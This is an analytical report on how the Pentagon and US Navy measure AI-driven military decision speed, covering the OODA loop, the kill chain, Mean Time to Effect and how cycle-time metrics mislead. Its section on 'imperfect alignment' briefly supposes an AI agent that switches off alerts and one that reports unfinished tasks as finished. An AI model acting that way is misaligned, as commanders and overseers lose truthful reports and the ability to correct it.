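# Decision speed as a measure of military AI advantage, and the risk of racing on it

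## The cycle from data to military action, and why its speed is measured

In the data-to-decision cycle, an armed force captures data, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out. A radar crew that spots an aircraft, reports it and fires on order completes the cycle in minutes or less, while a planning staff that studies satellite pictures before scheduling an air raid takes days. Artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten several steps in the cycle, especially sorting images, intercepts and reports, and armed forces increasingly judge their AI by the time it saves.

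Militaries have good reasons to time the cycle. Targets move, so a report of where a missile launcher stood an hour ago may be worthless. The opponent is also deciding and may act first. Time is also easier to record than the quality of a decision, because it takes only two timestamps.

### Boyd and the OODA loop

Most arguments for speed in war go back to John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who turned to military theory after retiring as a colonel. He published almost nothing and presented his ideas in slide talks, and Air University Press printed the slides two decades after his death. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018) starts from air combat. Boyd wanted a fighter that could both lose and gain energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly, because a pilot who slows and turns hard can make a pursuer overshoot. He concluded that a force should operate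 at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, known as the OODA loop. People observe what is happening, make sense of it (orient), decide and act, and the action changes the situation they must observe next.

A force gets inside an opponent's loop when it changes the situation before the opponent has finished responding to the last change. Boyd intended the damage to be mental. Opponents whose picture of events is no longer accurate begin to over-react and under-react, and their organisation falls into confusion. He also wanted a force to speed up its own actions and to slow the adversary's by hiding its movements or distorting what the other side sees, which means a force can gain on its opponent without becoming any faster itself.

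Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because experience, culture and habit shape what people notice, decide and do. A commander who has wrongly concluded that the main attack will come from the north will read new reports as confirmation, and faster reports will only deepen his error. Boyd scorned the usual remedy for failures of command, which was more sensors, computers and "fusion centers". He favored trust and shared experience, which let subordinates act on a commander's intent without waiting for orders. He warned that rapidity and variety without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and eventually chaos.

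The popular version leaves out most of this. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, described "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as the usual over-simplification. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, points out that Boyd never drew the familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle. In Boyd's final sketch, feedback runs between the steps, and orientation directly guides both observation and action. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* quotes Boyd's associate Chuck Spinney, who says that Boyd came to see "quickness" as the crucial factor and that a focus on absolute speed can mislead, because the loops of several opponents interact.

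Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, questions whether a model of two pilots in a dogfight applies to a whole campaign, where many people run loops at different paces and depend on one another. A large formation keeps observing while it plans, and starts thinking about the next operation before the current one ends. Because these steps overlap, there may be no single loop to time.

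### The kill chain

Targeting staffs work with something more concrete. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps:

- **Find:** sensors detect something that may be a target.
- **Fix:** analysts identify it and locate it precisely enough to strike.
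- **Track:** sensors keep hold of it.
- **Target:** staff choose a weapon, check legal limits and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
- **Engage:** a commander sends the order and a crew carries it out.
- **Assess:** analysts establish what the strike did.

The steps need not run in strict order, and staffs save time by running some of them in parallel.

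The six-step chain dates from the late 1990s, when General John Jumper of the US Air Force set a goal of striking newly found targets in under ten minutes. Many thought this unrealistic. In *It's About Time*, Benitez (2017) recalls a saying from that period that anyone who managed it had to be crazy.

An American strike on Baghdad on 7 April 2003 shows each step of the chain. Intelligence officers believed that Saddam Hussein was meeting others in a house in the Mansur district, reportedly because they had intercepted a satellite phone (find). Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* reports that the phone could be located only to within a hundred metres, while the bombs had a published accuracy of thirteen metres (fix). The Americans were following a phone and could not be sure who held it (track). They assigned the strike to a B-1B bomber already in the air, and a defence official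 later told Human Rights Watch that there had not been enough time to estimate civilian harm adequately (target). The bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs (engage). Afterwards the Pentagon could confirm only that there was a hole in the ground (assess). The strike killed about eighteen civilians but not Saddam Hussein.

Officials praised the strike's speed before they knew its result. The military put the time from first report to bombing at 45 minutes, and Garamone (2003), in *B-1B Crew Details Mission Against Leadership Target*, reported the crew's figure of 12 minutes from receiving the mission, calling it "a great demonstration" of flexibility. The United States launched fifty such strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and Human Rights Watch found that none killed the intended person. That August, an Air Force study of similar strikes in Afghanistan found no mechanism for measuring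 how well the process performed and called for "meaningful metrics". The demand to measure performance, of which speed is only a part, is therefore more than twenty years old.

### Engagement, adaptation and adoption

Official statements about speed often run together three cycles that start and stop at different points.

| Cycle | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
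| Engagement | a sensor detects something | the force acts against it | seconds to days |
| Adaptation | a force captures new data | units field a changed tactic, model or software update | hours to months |
| Adoption | a developer releases a new AI model | military units use it | often months |

The kill chain belongs to the engagement cycle. The US Air Force allows minutes for a fleeting target and 72 to 96 hours for one it plans for in advance. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021) cites a 2020 US Army test in which a person still approved the shot but AI, by the Army's account, cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

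Drone warfare in Ukraine is the clearest case of adaptation. Russian jamming was cutting the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) recounts that Ukraine responded in 2024 with image-tracking software. The pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. The delays in this cycle are often clerical. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a Navy strategy built around faster learning of this kind. While that strategy was still in preparation, the official responsible for it told Breaking Defense (2025) that the process could not run in real time if people had to read security classification guides to find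 out what they may share.

Adoption speed is how quickly the military puts a tool into use. In December 2025 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered Google's Gemini, and directed all personnel to start using it in their work at once. An order can bring a tool into use quickly on an ordinary office network, but classified networks take longer because engineers must fit each model into protected systems. During the Pentagon's dispute with one AI supplier in 2026, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that he could not simply switch on others.

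In announcing its 2026 strategy, the U.S. Navy promised to "out-learn and out-fight any adversary", to get data and AI into use quickly, and to make faster, better decisions. These promises cover three separate cycles of adaptation, adoption and engagement. The Navy's main measure, Mean Time to Effect, also covers more than one cycle, because it runs from data capture to either a military effect or an adaptation. A gain in one cycle doesn't necessarily carry over to another. A unit could receive every new model within a week and still take an hour to approve a strike. A drone team could find and attack a vehicle in two minutes and still lose every drone to jamming because nobody has updated the guidance software since last year.

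### Latency and throughput

A second ambiguity lies in the word "faster". Latency is how long one case takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many cases a force finishes per hour or day. The US Air Force's daily schedule of missions, the air tasking order, shows how far apart they can be. Staffs finish one order a day. Yet the U.S. Air Force usually has five in progress at once, from the one whose objects planners are still discussing to the one whose results analysts are assessing, so each takes about five days to pass through. In a steady process the three quantities fit together:

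*cases in progress = throughput × latency*

A staff that issues one order a day and takes five days to produce each one has five orders in progress at any time. Adding a second staff would double the throughput to two orders a day, but the latency would still be five days.

The Army's 20 seconds is a latency. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, which is a throughput. In principle, one team could reach that rate by handling each target in 86 seconds, or 500 teams could reach it while taking twelve hours over each.

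Raising throughput at one step can even increase the latency of the whole cycle. Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to check each object the software flags, or 30 an hour, and the software starts flagging 40 an hour. The backlog grows by ten an hour, so after six hours a new detection waits two hours to be checked. Convery calls better collection a "double-edged sword" because it adds to what analysts must absorb. Moving the work can help more than speeding it up. The US National Security Agency began processing intelligence inside Iraq in 2007, and according to Goldman and Grossman, the intelligence then reached troops in hours or even minutes instead of days and weeks.

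### Software that recommends and weapons that select

Much of the current debate about speed concerns the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and command, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how it works. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other feeds onto one map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets. When a user picks one, the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or weapons that could strike it. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

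Maven is decision-support software that makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human input. Benitez describes an intermediate arrangement in which a missile flies towards an area, finds a target on the way and sends back evidence for a person to approve. The Ukrainian tracking drone engages by itself after the pilot selects the target. In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets safeguards for autonomous systems, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires officials to review the directive every year.

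With decision-support software, the time a person spends checking is part of the latency. Once the machine steps take only seconds, that checking time is what remains, so it is the obvious thing to cut next. Convery expects the speed of war to force some human steps out of the chain. Johnson, in a critique of automating the OODA loop, argues that human involvement in strategic judgement becomes more important as AI spreads through warfare.

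### When a faster cycle wins

The Pentagon hopes to gain what it calls decision advantage, the ability to make and carry out better decisions sooner than an opponent. The case for it is serious. Suppose one force needs 20 minutes to get from observation to action and its opponent needs 60. By the time the slower side acts, its information is an hour old and the faster side has acted three times. The slower side may send troops to a crossing that the enemy has already left. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, as quoted in Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, credits Boyd with a stronger claim, that the faster side's advantage "increases with each cycle."

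If cycle times are fixed, the slower side is always three moves behind. The lag grows only if the slower side slows down further, say from 60 minutes per cycle to 80 and then 100, as officers stop to query reports that no longer make sense. Boyd expected this slowdown, which is why he cared so much about confusion.

The claim holds only if the faster side's decisions are good enough, its forces can act on them in time, and delay hurts the opponent.

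How certain an identification must be depends on the target. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can accept a rough identification because they may lose the ship if they wait. A staff about to bomb a house in a city needs a more certain one, as the Mansur strike showed. The U.S. Air Force tells its commanders that compressing the decision cycle increases risk because it leaves less time for coordination. The dangers it lists include friendly fire, civilian deaths, and two crews wasting weapons on one target. It also tells commanders to weigh these dangers against the danger of striking too late.

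Faster decisions can shorten an engagement only so far, because weapons take time to reach their targets. Benitez notes that a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound takes 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. If the decision beforehand also takes 20 minutes, the whole engagement lasts 40 minutes. Cutting the decision to 20 seconds, as in the Army's test, reduces the total to 20 minutes and 20 seconds. Making the decision sixty times faster therefore makes the engagement only about twice as fast. Any large further saving has to come from a faster missile or a closer launcher.

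The value of speed depends partly on the opponent. A bridge does not move, so a force that takes four days to plan an attack on it may lose nothing by waiting. Daniels adds that rushing through one's own loop can be less useful than acting when the adversary is most exposed, and that an adversary may not make decisions as one assumes. An army in prepared defences can leave many of an attacker's moves unanswered, but not indefinitely. In the German attack of 1940, one of Boyd's own examples, German forces went round the main fortifications of the Maginot Line and left the French command reacting to positions that the Germans had already passed.

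## How the Pentagon and the US Navy made cycle time a target

In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast its leading projects move and to report the figures every month. Six months later the US Navy adopted Mean Time to Effect as its main measure of how well it uses data and AI. People across the American military now have to produce these measurements.

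### The January memorandum

Hegseth's department issued three memoranda on 9 January, and he presented the programme in a speech three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the Department of War's memorandum on AI strategy (2026), he calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". The fastest runner wins a race, but in combat speed helps only if the decisions are also good enough, and Hegseth does not argue that they will be.

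Hegseth tells officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Cycle time is a duration, such as the hours between a report and a strike, and an adoption rate is the share of people or units using a tool, such as the fraction of staff officers who use it each week. He directs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's shared AI programmes, to set up metrics of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven showcase efforts, the Pace-Setting Projects. He defines neither term. Deployment velocity presumably means how quickly new software reaches its users, and operational cycle time how long a military task takes once they have it. A project could score well on deployment velocity by shipping weekly updates that don't save its users any time.

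The reports go to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael has told the department to match the speed of private AI companies, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. The memorandum sets no date for defining the metrics, but Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define the deployment metrics in remarks that Air University published.

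The seven projects have little in common. The last column below shows which cycle each one seems mainly to serve, though Hegseth does not classify them this way.

| Project | Purpose | Main cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | adaptation |
| Agent Network | AI agents help run battles, from campaign planning to the kill chain | engagement |
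| Ender's Foundry | faster simulation, feeding into development and operations | adaptation |
| Open Arsenal | technical intelligence leads to new weapons sooner | adaptation |
| Project Grant | "dynamic pressure" replaces static postures in deterrence | unclear |
| GenAI.mil | three million personnel get leading commercial models | adoption |
| Enterprise Agents | offices get a playbook for building and using AI agents | adoption |

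Of the seven projects, only Open Arsenal has even a rough target time, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Engineers might change the settings of an existing jammer in hours, but they could not build a new missile that quickly. All seven project leaders must show progress every month, and the units meant to take over each tool had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026.

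Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow soon after. The CDAO ranks this longer list "by speed and impact", but Hegseth gives no rule for weighing the two. A maintenance tool that cuts a two-week job to one week saves more time than a targeting tool that cuts a ten-minute job to eight, both in total and as a share of the job. But a commander under missile attack would rather have the targeting tool.

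### New models within 30 days

Hegseth does set a number for adoption. The CDAO must arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the newest models can be in use within 30 days of public release, and he makes this "a primary procurement criterion". He argues that the department should not be working with models that are months or years old. Read strictly, the order requires companies and military networks to be able to deliver within 30 days, but it does not require any unit to switch. Hegseth also does not define when a model counts as deployed. Putting it on one unclassified website might be enough, or it might have to reach ships and secret networks as well, since he wants rapid updates "across all echelons".

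The 30-day rule limits how long testing can take. If a company releases a new model every 60 days and the Pentagon takes the full 30 days to install each one, units have the newest model half the time. If testing took 75 days, a newer model would already be out by the time each one went into use. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for military programme managers, discusses the 30-day requirement alongside the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which binds the department regardless of any memorandum.

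The rule also works only if companies sell on the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth wants models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Decoder reports that the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The 30-day deadline has no effect on a company's models while such a dispute lasts.

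### Money follows the metrics

Hegseth directs the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and what the system does for the mission, and he wants decisions about funding or retiring systems to be based "principally" on those measurements. He also expects teams to try AI in the field, gather feedback within days and release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", but none of the metrics he orders would show how fast the enemy adapts.

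Usage is the easiest of these to count, but the first published counts already conflict. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reported that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at launch. The Pentagon's AI office said the same month that just over 1.6 million people had used the platform at least once in its first six months. If both figures were right, more than nine in ten of the people who had tried it would be using it every day. The "daily" figure more probably counts everyone who had signed in at least once. An official who funds platforms by usage would need to know which it is. On mission impact, the AI office said only that users had cut "many tasks from months to days", which nobody can check without knowing the tasks.

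Hegseth does not ask for a system's error rate, though the mission-impact metrics could include it. The closest he comes is an order for benchmarks of "model objectivity", which are meant to exclude models with what he regards as ideological tuning. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to fielding, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law.

### What "imperfect alignment" may mean

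Just before ordering the cycle-time metrics, Hegseth asks officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He does not define "alignment", which could have either of two meanings here.

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers and users intend. A badly aligned AI agent ordered to keep a supply route open might switch off the alerts that report it closed. The Decoder interprets Hegseth's sentence in this sense, which would mean he accepts that the military will field some AI that does things nobody wanted.

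In large organisations, "alignment" can also mean that plans, policies and departments fit together, so Hegseth may simply be telling officials not to wait until every office agrees. His two other uses of the word give this reading some support, since one is about following the president's AI plan and the other is about bringing older policy guidance into line with his own. The sentence also appears in a paragraph about pace, and he discusses the behaviour of models on the next page, under "Responsible AI".

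The Navy copied the sentence into its own strategy. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* reports that officials are to rank possible uses of AI by feasibility, impact and "alignment", which in that list must mean fit with the Navy's missions. This makes the bureaucratic meaning somewhat more likely in both texts. But the technical meaning was already common when Hegseth signed, and readers who take the sentence that way will act on that reading.

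If testers found that a planning agent sometimes reports unfinished tasks as finished, an official who reads "alignment" in the technical sense could cite Hegseth's sentence as a reason to field the agent anyway. In the bureaucratic sense of the word, the sentence has no bearing on the defect. Neither Hegseth nor the Navy estimates the size of either risk.

The Pentagon also has few people whose job is to look for such defects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026, a month after the memorandum (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

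### Wagner's "digital OODA loop"

The Navy's strategy began with a narrower complaint, several months before Hegseth's order. In August 2025 Stuart Wagner, the chief data and AI officer of the Department of the Navy (which includes the Marine Corps), told an audience in Virginia that the fleet collected enormous amounts of data and learned little from it. Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025) reports his examples. Combat aircraft have little storage, so crews often record one flight over the last before anyone has downloaded it. "We were treating it like trash," Wagner said. Warships' connections to shore are so slow that flying a hard drive home can be quicker than transmitting its contents. New software for analysing the data then needs cybersecurity approval, which can take months.

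Wagner called his remedy "a digital OODA loop". Forces at sea would send their data quickly to powerful AI systems ashore, specialists would use the analysis to write new tactics or software, and the fleet would receive the changes while they were still useful. He was describing the adaptation cycle, and he cited Ukraine, where he said each side counters the other's innovations in less than a day. He also pointed to 2027, the date by which China's leader has told his forces to be ready to take Taiwan. Wagner argued that the Navy could not build a new fleet by then but could improve its existing one.

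Wagner's argument is better than the slogan that speed wins, because he identifies a specific waste. The Navy pays to collect data and then erases it. His argument is also closer to Boyd than most uses of the OODA loop, since he wants speed in order to correct what the fleet believes about its opponent. He proposed trying unvetted software on isolated networks, where a bug or hidden malware could not reach the rest of the department, rather than skipping checks altogether.

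Wagner expected the strategy to be signed within a month or so, but the Navy took another eleven months to release it. Sources disagree on the date. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gives 15 June 2026. The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), dated 14 July, says the strategy's approval was announced "this month", and DefenseScoop also dates the public release to 14 July. July is better supported, and MeriTalk's June may be a mistake. The Navy's announcement does not give the day on which Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed the strategy.

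In his foreword, Cao writes that "speed is the decisive variable in maintaining dominance", whereas Hegseth had named two decisive variables, cycle time and adoption rates.

### The five stages of Bits2Effects

The Navy calls the path from raw data ("bits") to military results ("effects") the Bits2Effects Cycle. Barrett (2026), an editor at Military Times, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* both describe its five stages. In an invented example of how the stages connect, a destroyer meets an attack drone whose radio signal the ship's software does not recognise.

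The first stage is collection. The ship's sensors record the signal automatically, and the crew keeps the recording. The Navy fails at this stage whenever an aircrew overwrites the previous flight's recording.

In the second stage, transport, the recording travels to a place with enough computing power to process it. This is hard if the enemy is jamming communications or the ship must stay silent to avoid detection. The Decoder reports that the Navy also plans to run language models and AI agents on ships and with Marine units, so that some of the analysis can be done without a link to shore.

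Classification and access come third. Someone must decide how secret the recording is and who may see it, and the Navy wants to automate more of that work. Wagner had warned that a language model could not simply take over, because the rules are numerous, unclear and sometimes contradictory, and staff respond by marking everything as classified to be safe. He wanted officials to rewrite the rules to be consistent, encode them in a system that always gives the same answer to the same question, and only then train language models on them. The wider Pentagon has since started working on the same problem. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) quotes a memo that attributes "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures.

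In the fourth stage, development and analytics, engineers work out how the drone's signal differs from known ones and change the ship's detection software. They need computing power and AI tools, and the Navy needs more engineers.

The fifth stage combines testing with use. Testers check the new software, the Navy installs it on ships, and the next drone attack provides data for another round. Testing counts toward cycle time, so a manager who must reduce cycle time can do so by testing less.

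Each stage depends on the one before, and MeriTalk reports that the Navy therefore intends to use the cycle to find bottlenecks. Suppose the destroyer's recording spends 3 days in transport, 12 in classification, 4 in analysis and 6 in testing and installation, 25 days in all. An AI tool that halves the analysis time saves 2 days, or 8 per cent of the total, while halving the classification time saves 6 days, or 24 per cent. The framework is valuable when used this way because it directs attention to delays that are unrelated to the AI's capability.

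### Mean Time to Effect

Mean Time to Effect (MTTE) times the whole path, from the capture of data to a concrete response or adaptation. For a set of cases, the mean is:

*MTTE = sum of (time of effect − time of capture) ÷ number of cases*

The Navy wants to minimise cycle time because learning accumulates. According to its strategy, in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". If each adaptation starts when the last one ends, a force that takes 25 days per adaptation can complete 12 in a 300-day war, while one that takes 10 days can complete 30. Making more changes helps only if most of them are improvements.

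*Mean time to effect* (2026), a marketing post by Domino, a software company with Navy contracts, states that the strategy's goal is a lower MTTE than the enemy's. The Navy's own announcement contains no such target, and neither do the accounts by Barrett, DefenseScoop, GovCIO Media & Research and MeriTalk. The goal is consistent with the strategy's reasoning, which is about two sides, but Domino's post alone is weak evidence that it is official policy.

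Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that the service instead judges its investments against a "previous baseline", by what a process costs, how long it takes and how far the Navy has compressed the OODA loop. He would like to bring the loop down to "infinitesimally small numbers". This baseline shows whether the Navy has become faster but not whether it is faster than an opponent, so a fall from 25 days to 10 would count as a success even if the opponent needed only five.

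### The AI War Council and the deadlines

Cao directed the Navy to set up an AI War Council that decides which uses of AI come first and arranges the resources for them. Its most unusual task is to approve, in advance, wartime changes to data sharing, classification and the authority to deploy AI. If the council does this well, commanders will not lose days at the start of a war waiting for permission to share a recording with an ally. The risk is that officials will approve these changes in peacetime without knowing the circumstances in which commanders will use them.

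A second body, the Data and AI Adaptation Team, has to choose which Bits2Effects cycles matter most and report on their performance. Most of the Navy's deadlines fall in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. DefenseScoop, GovCIO Media & Research and MeriTalk give these:

| By the end of | The Navy is to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | set up the AI War Council; start reporting cycle performance; take on at least five AI capabilities or supporting technologies; begin putting generative AI on ships; hold a hackathon every quarter |
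| March 2027 | deliver automated security classification; demonstrate a flow of operational data from the field to central systems |
| September 2027 | merge duplicate data and analytics services |
| September 2029 | double its number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers |

Most of these deadlines concern activity, although Fanelli praised the strategy as guidance "to stop focusing on the activity only" and to connect everything to an outcome. The Navy can meet them by creating a council, holding hackathons and hiring engineers, and none of the deadlines sets a target in days for MTTE.

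### What the Pentagon and the Navy have not defined

An analyst calculating MTTE for the destroyer's drone would have trouble choosing the first timestamp, because the ship records signals continuously. If the new signal stands out only after three weeks of recordings, the clock could start at the first recording, at the recording that made the pattern visible, or at the moment an analyst noticed it. The choice could change the result by weeks, and neither the Navy's announcement nor the press accounts of the strategy specify which to use.

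It is also unclear when the clock stops. The crew may shoot the drone down 30 seconds after detecting it, which is a concrete response to new data. The software update from the same recording is an adaptation, and it arrives on day 25. An update might count as an effect when the first ship installs it or when the last one does, and a new tactic might count when an officer writes it down or when a crew first uses it. Most recordings lead to no effect, and the Navy has not explained whether the average includes them.

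MTTE also does not measure whether an effect is good. If the updated software mistook airliners for drones, MTTE would be the same as for a correct update. The published descriptions of the measure do not pair it with an error rate. They also give no figure for any adversary and no method for estimating one, so even if Domino is right about the goal, nobody outside the Navy could tell whether the service was meeting it.

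Hegseth's metrics have the same gaps, except that the 30-day rule has a clear starting point, because a model's release date is public.

### The Air Force sets no number

The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared its AI strategy for publication on 17 April. The strategy shares Hegseth's sense of urgency and promises to shorten the time from sensor to shooter, but it says American advantage depends on "the speed and quality of our decisions". Its plans for the OODA loop are mainly about quality. AI should improve what people observe, help them make sense of it and inform their decisions better. This emphasis is consistent with Boyd's view that orientation was the most important part of the loop.

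The Air Force sets no cycle-time target and has no equivalent of MTTE, though an implementation plan is to follow. Without such a figure, its officers are not tempted to make worse decisions to improve it, but Congress will have little evidence to judge whether the promised acceleration has happened.

The Air Force is as impatient about testing as Hegseth is. It wants testers to work "at the speed of war" and to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". It does ask them to seek more assurance for riskier missions, so a targeting tool would need stronger evidence than a scheduling tool. But the board that oversees data and AI is to shift from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", which makes it less clear who would insist on the stronger evidence.

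### Results so far, and a renamed office

Few results have reached the public. The monthly reports on the Pace-Setting Projects go to two officials. As of early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor the Navy appears to have published a cycle-time or MTTE figure. The Adaptation Team's first reports are due by the end of December, and the Navy has not promised to release them.

Domino presents its own work as an example of a lower MTTE. Its Project AMMO updates the software that underwater drones use to recognise mines. The company reports that retraining a model now takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and that installing it on the vehicles takes 6 days instead of 6 months. In 2026, the Navy awarded Domino a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million. But the project dates from 2022, so the strategy did not cause these large gains. The two figures also cover only the later part of the Bits2Effects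 Cycle and leave out the time spent collecting sonar data, moving it ashore and clearing it for use.

The office responsible for Hegseth's metrics, the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Navy issued its own instruction in October (Simkins, 2026, *A 'super' rebrand*). *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue without interruption. The new term marks no technical advance and changes no regulation. Anyone looking for the office's figures will now have to search for both names, and for "SI" as well as "AI".

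It has become harder to find out who is responsible for those figures. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source said that the previous director had left and that several other senior jobs were vacant. In January Hegseth had promised "single accountable leaders" for the seven Pace-Setting Projects, but the website no longer lists them.

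## How to time a cycle, and how the figure misleads

An officer who has to report a cycle time must make the choices that Hegseth and the Navy left open. The officer should make them before anyone collects data, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever definition gives the best number. The officer chooses the cycle, defines the events that start and stop the clock, timestamps every stage, keeps abandoned and failed cases in the count, finds a fair baseline, and reports both the average time and how widely the times vary.

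In an invented example, a Navy team takes 100 hours on average to update the software that patrol aircraft use to recognise enemy radars.

| Stage | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | an aircraft records an unfamiliar radar | 2 |
| Move | the recording travels to a computing centre ashore | 20 |
| Classify | security staff decide who may see it | 40 |
| Analyse | engineers identify the radar and change the software | 30 |
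| Test and employ | testers check the update and crews install it | 8 |

### Choosing the cycle and its end points

The team's 100-hour update was an adaptation cycle. When an aircraft detects a known radar and its crew turns away, the crew completes an engagement cycle, perhaps in 36 seconds. Averaging the update with 99 such turns would give about one hour, which is far from the length of either. This mistake is easy to make with the Navy's MTTE because it counts both military effects and adaptations.

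The clock should start and stop at events that are recorded automatically. DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams perform, offers a good model. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines "change lead time" as the time from when a programmer commits a change to the shared code until the change is in use, and computers log both moments. For the radar team, the clock could start when an aircraft first records the radar and stop when 90 per cent of the aircraft run the new software.

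Any organisation looks quicker if the clock starts late. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, has struggled with this for years. U.S. Medicine describes a heart patient whose request was dated 28 June 2021. On 21 July, staff created an appointment for 2 September. The wait was 66 days from the request, but only 43 from the day staff created the appointment.

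Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have also argued over when to start the clock, a moment they call "time 0". *Reducing mortality in severe sepsis*, a Portuguese study of nearly 900 patients, started it at arrival in hospital and warned that starting it at diagnosis can falsely reassure doctors. Timed from diagnosis, a hospital that took ten hours to recognise sepsis and one hour to treat it would score one hour. The radar team would make the same error if it started the clock when an engineer first noticed the new signal.

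The stop event can also mislead. The Pentagon has a rapid pathway that weapon programmes are supposed to complete in five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that programmes are reaching the end of it without anything units can use. Measuring time to the end of the pathway would count them as finished.

### Timing every stage and keeping the failures

The total time for a cycle shows whether a change helped, but not which steps it shortened. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, recommend a timestamp at each step of the OODA loop to reveal bottlenecks. They cite a student simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI decision aids cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. A unit whose cycle is mostly waiting for approval cannot tell from those totals whether it would save the same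 3.3 minutes.

It also helps to record when work arrives at a stage and when someone starts on it. A security officer may spend only one of the radar team's 40 hours of classification reading the recording, which sits in a queue for the other 39. Software that reads faster could then save an hour at most, while a second officer on the night shift could save far more.

The count should include every case that starts, even those that fail or are abandoned. In a 2014 investigation of the Department of Veterans Affairs' Phoenix hospitals, the department's inspector general found 1,400 veterans on the official waiting list for primary care and more than 3,500 others who were not on it. Those others could not raise the official average wait, however long they waited.

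The radar team has a harder problem, because most recordings contain nothing new and should never lead to an update. The team can open a case whenever a person or program flags a recording as unfamiliar, and backdate its start to the moment of capture. If the team opens ten cases and finishes six, the average of the six leaves out the other four. As long as more than half of the cases are finished, the officer can still report a median (the middle value when the times are sorted) for all ten by ranking the unfinished cases as slower than the finished ones.

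### Finding a fair baseline

Fanelli judges Navy processes against their own "previous baseline", which is fair only if the work stays the same. A similar problem arises in American hospitals, which must report whether sepsis patients receive certain treatments within three and six hours. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examined patients at four teaching hospitals between 2019 and 2022. Patients whose care met the deadlines appeared to do better, but the benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how difficult the cases were.

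A military version of this mistake would be to time the old method during a crisis, when strange signals arrive every day, and the new one in a quiet month. Harvey warns against comparing very different kinds of software, and against blending figures across teams whose circumstances differ. The radar team could avoid both problems by tossing a coin to decide whether each new recording goes through the old process or the new one. The team will need more recordings if the times vary widely.

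### Why the mean is not enough

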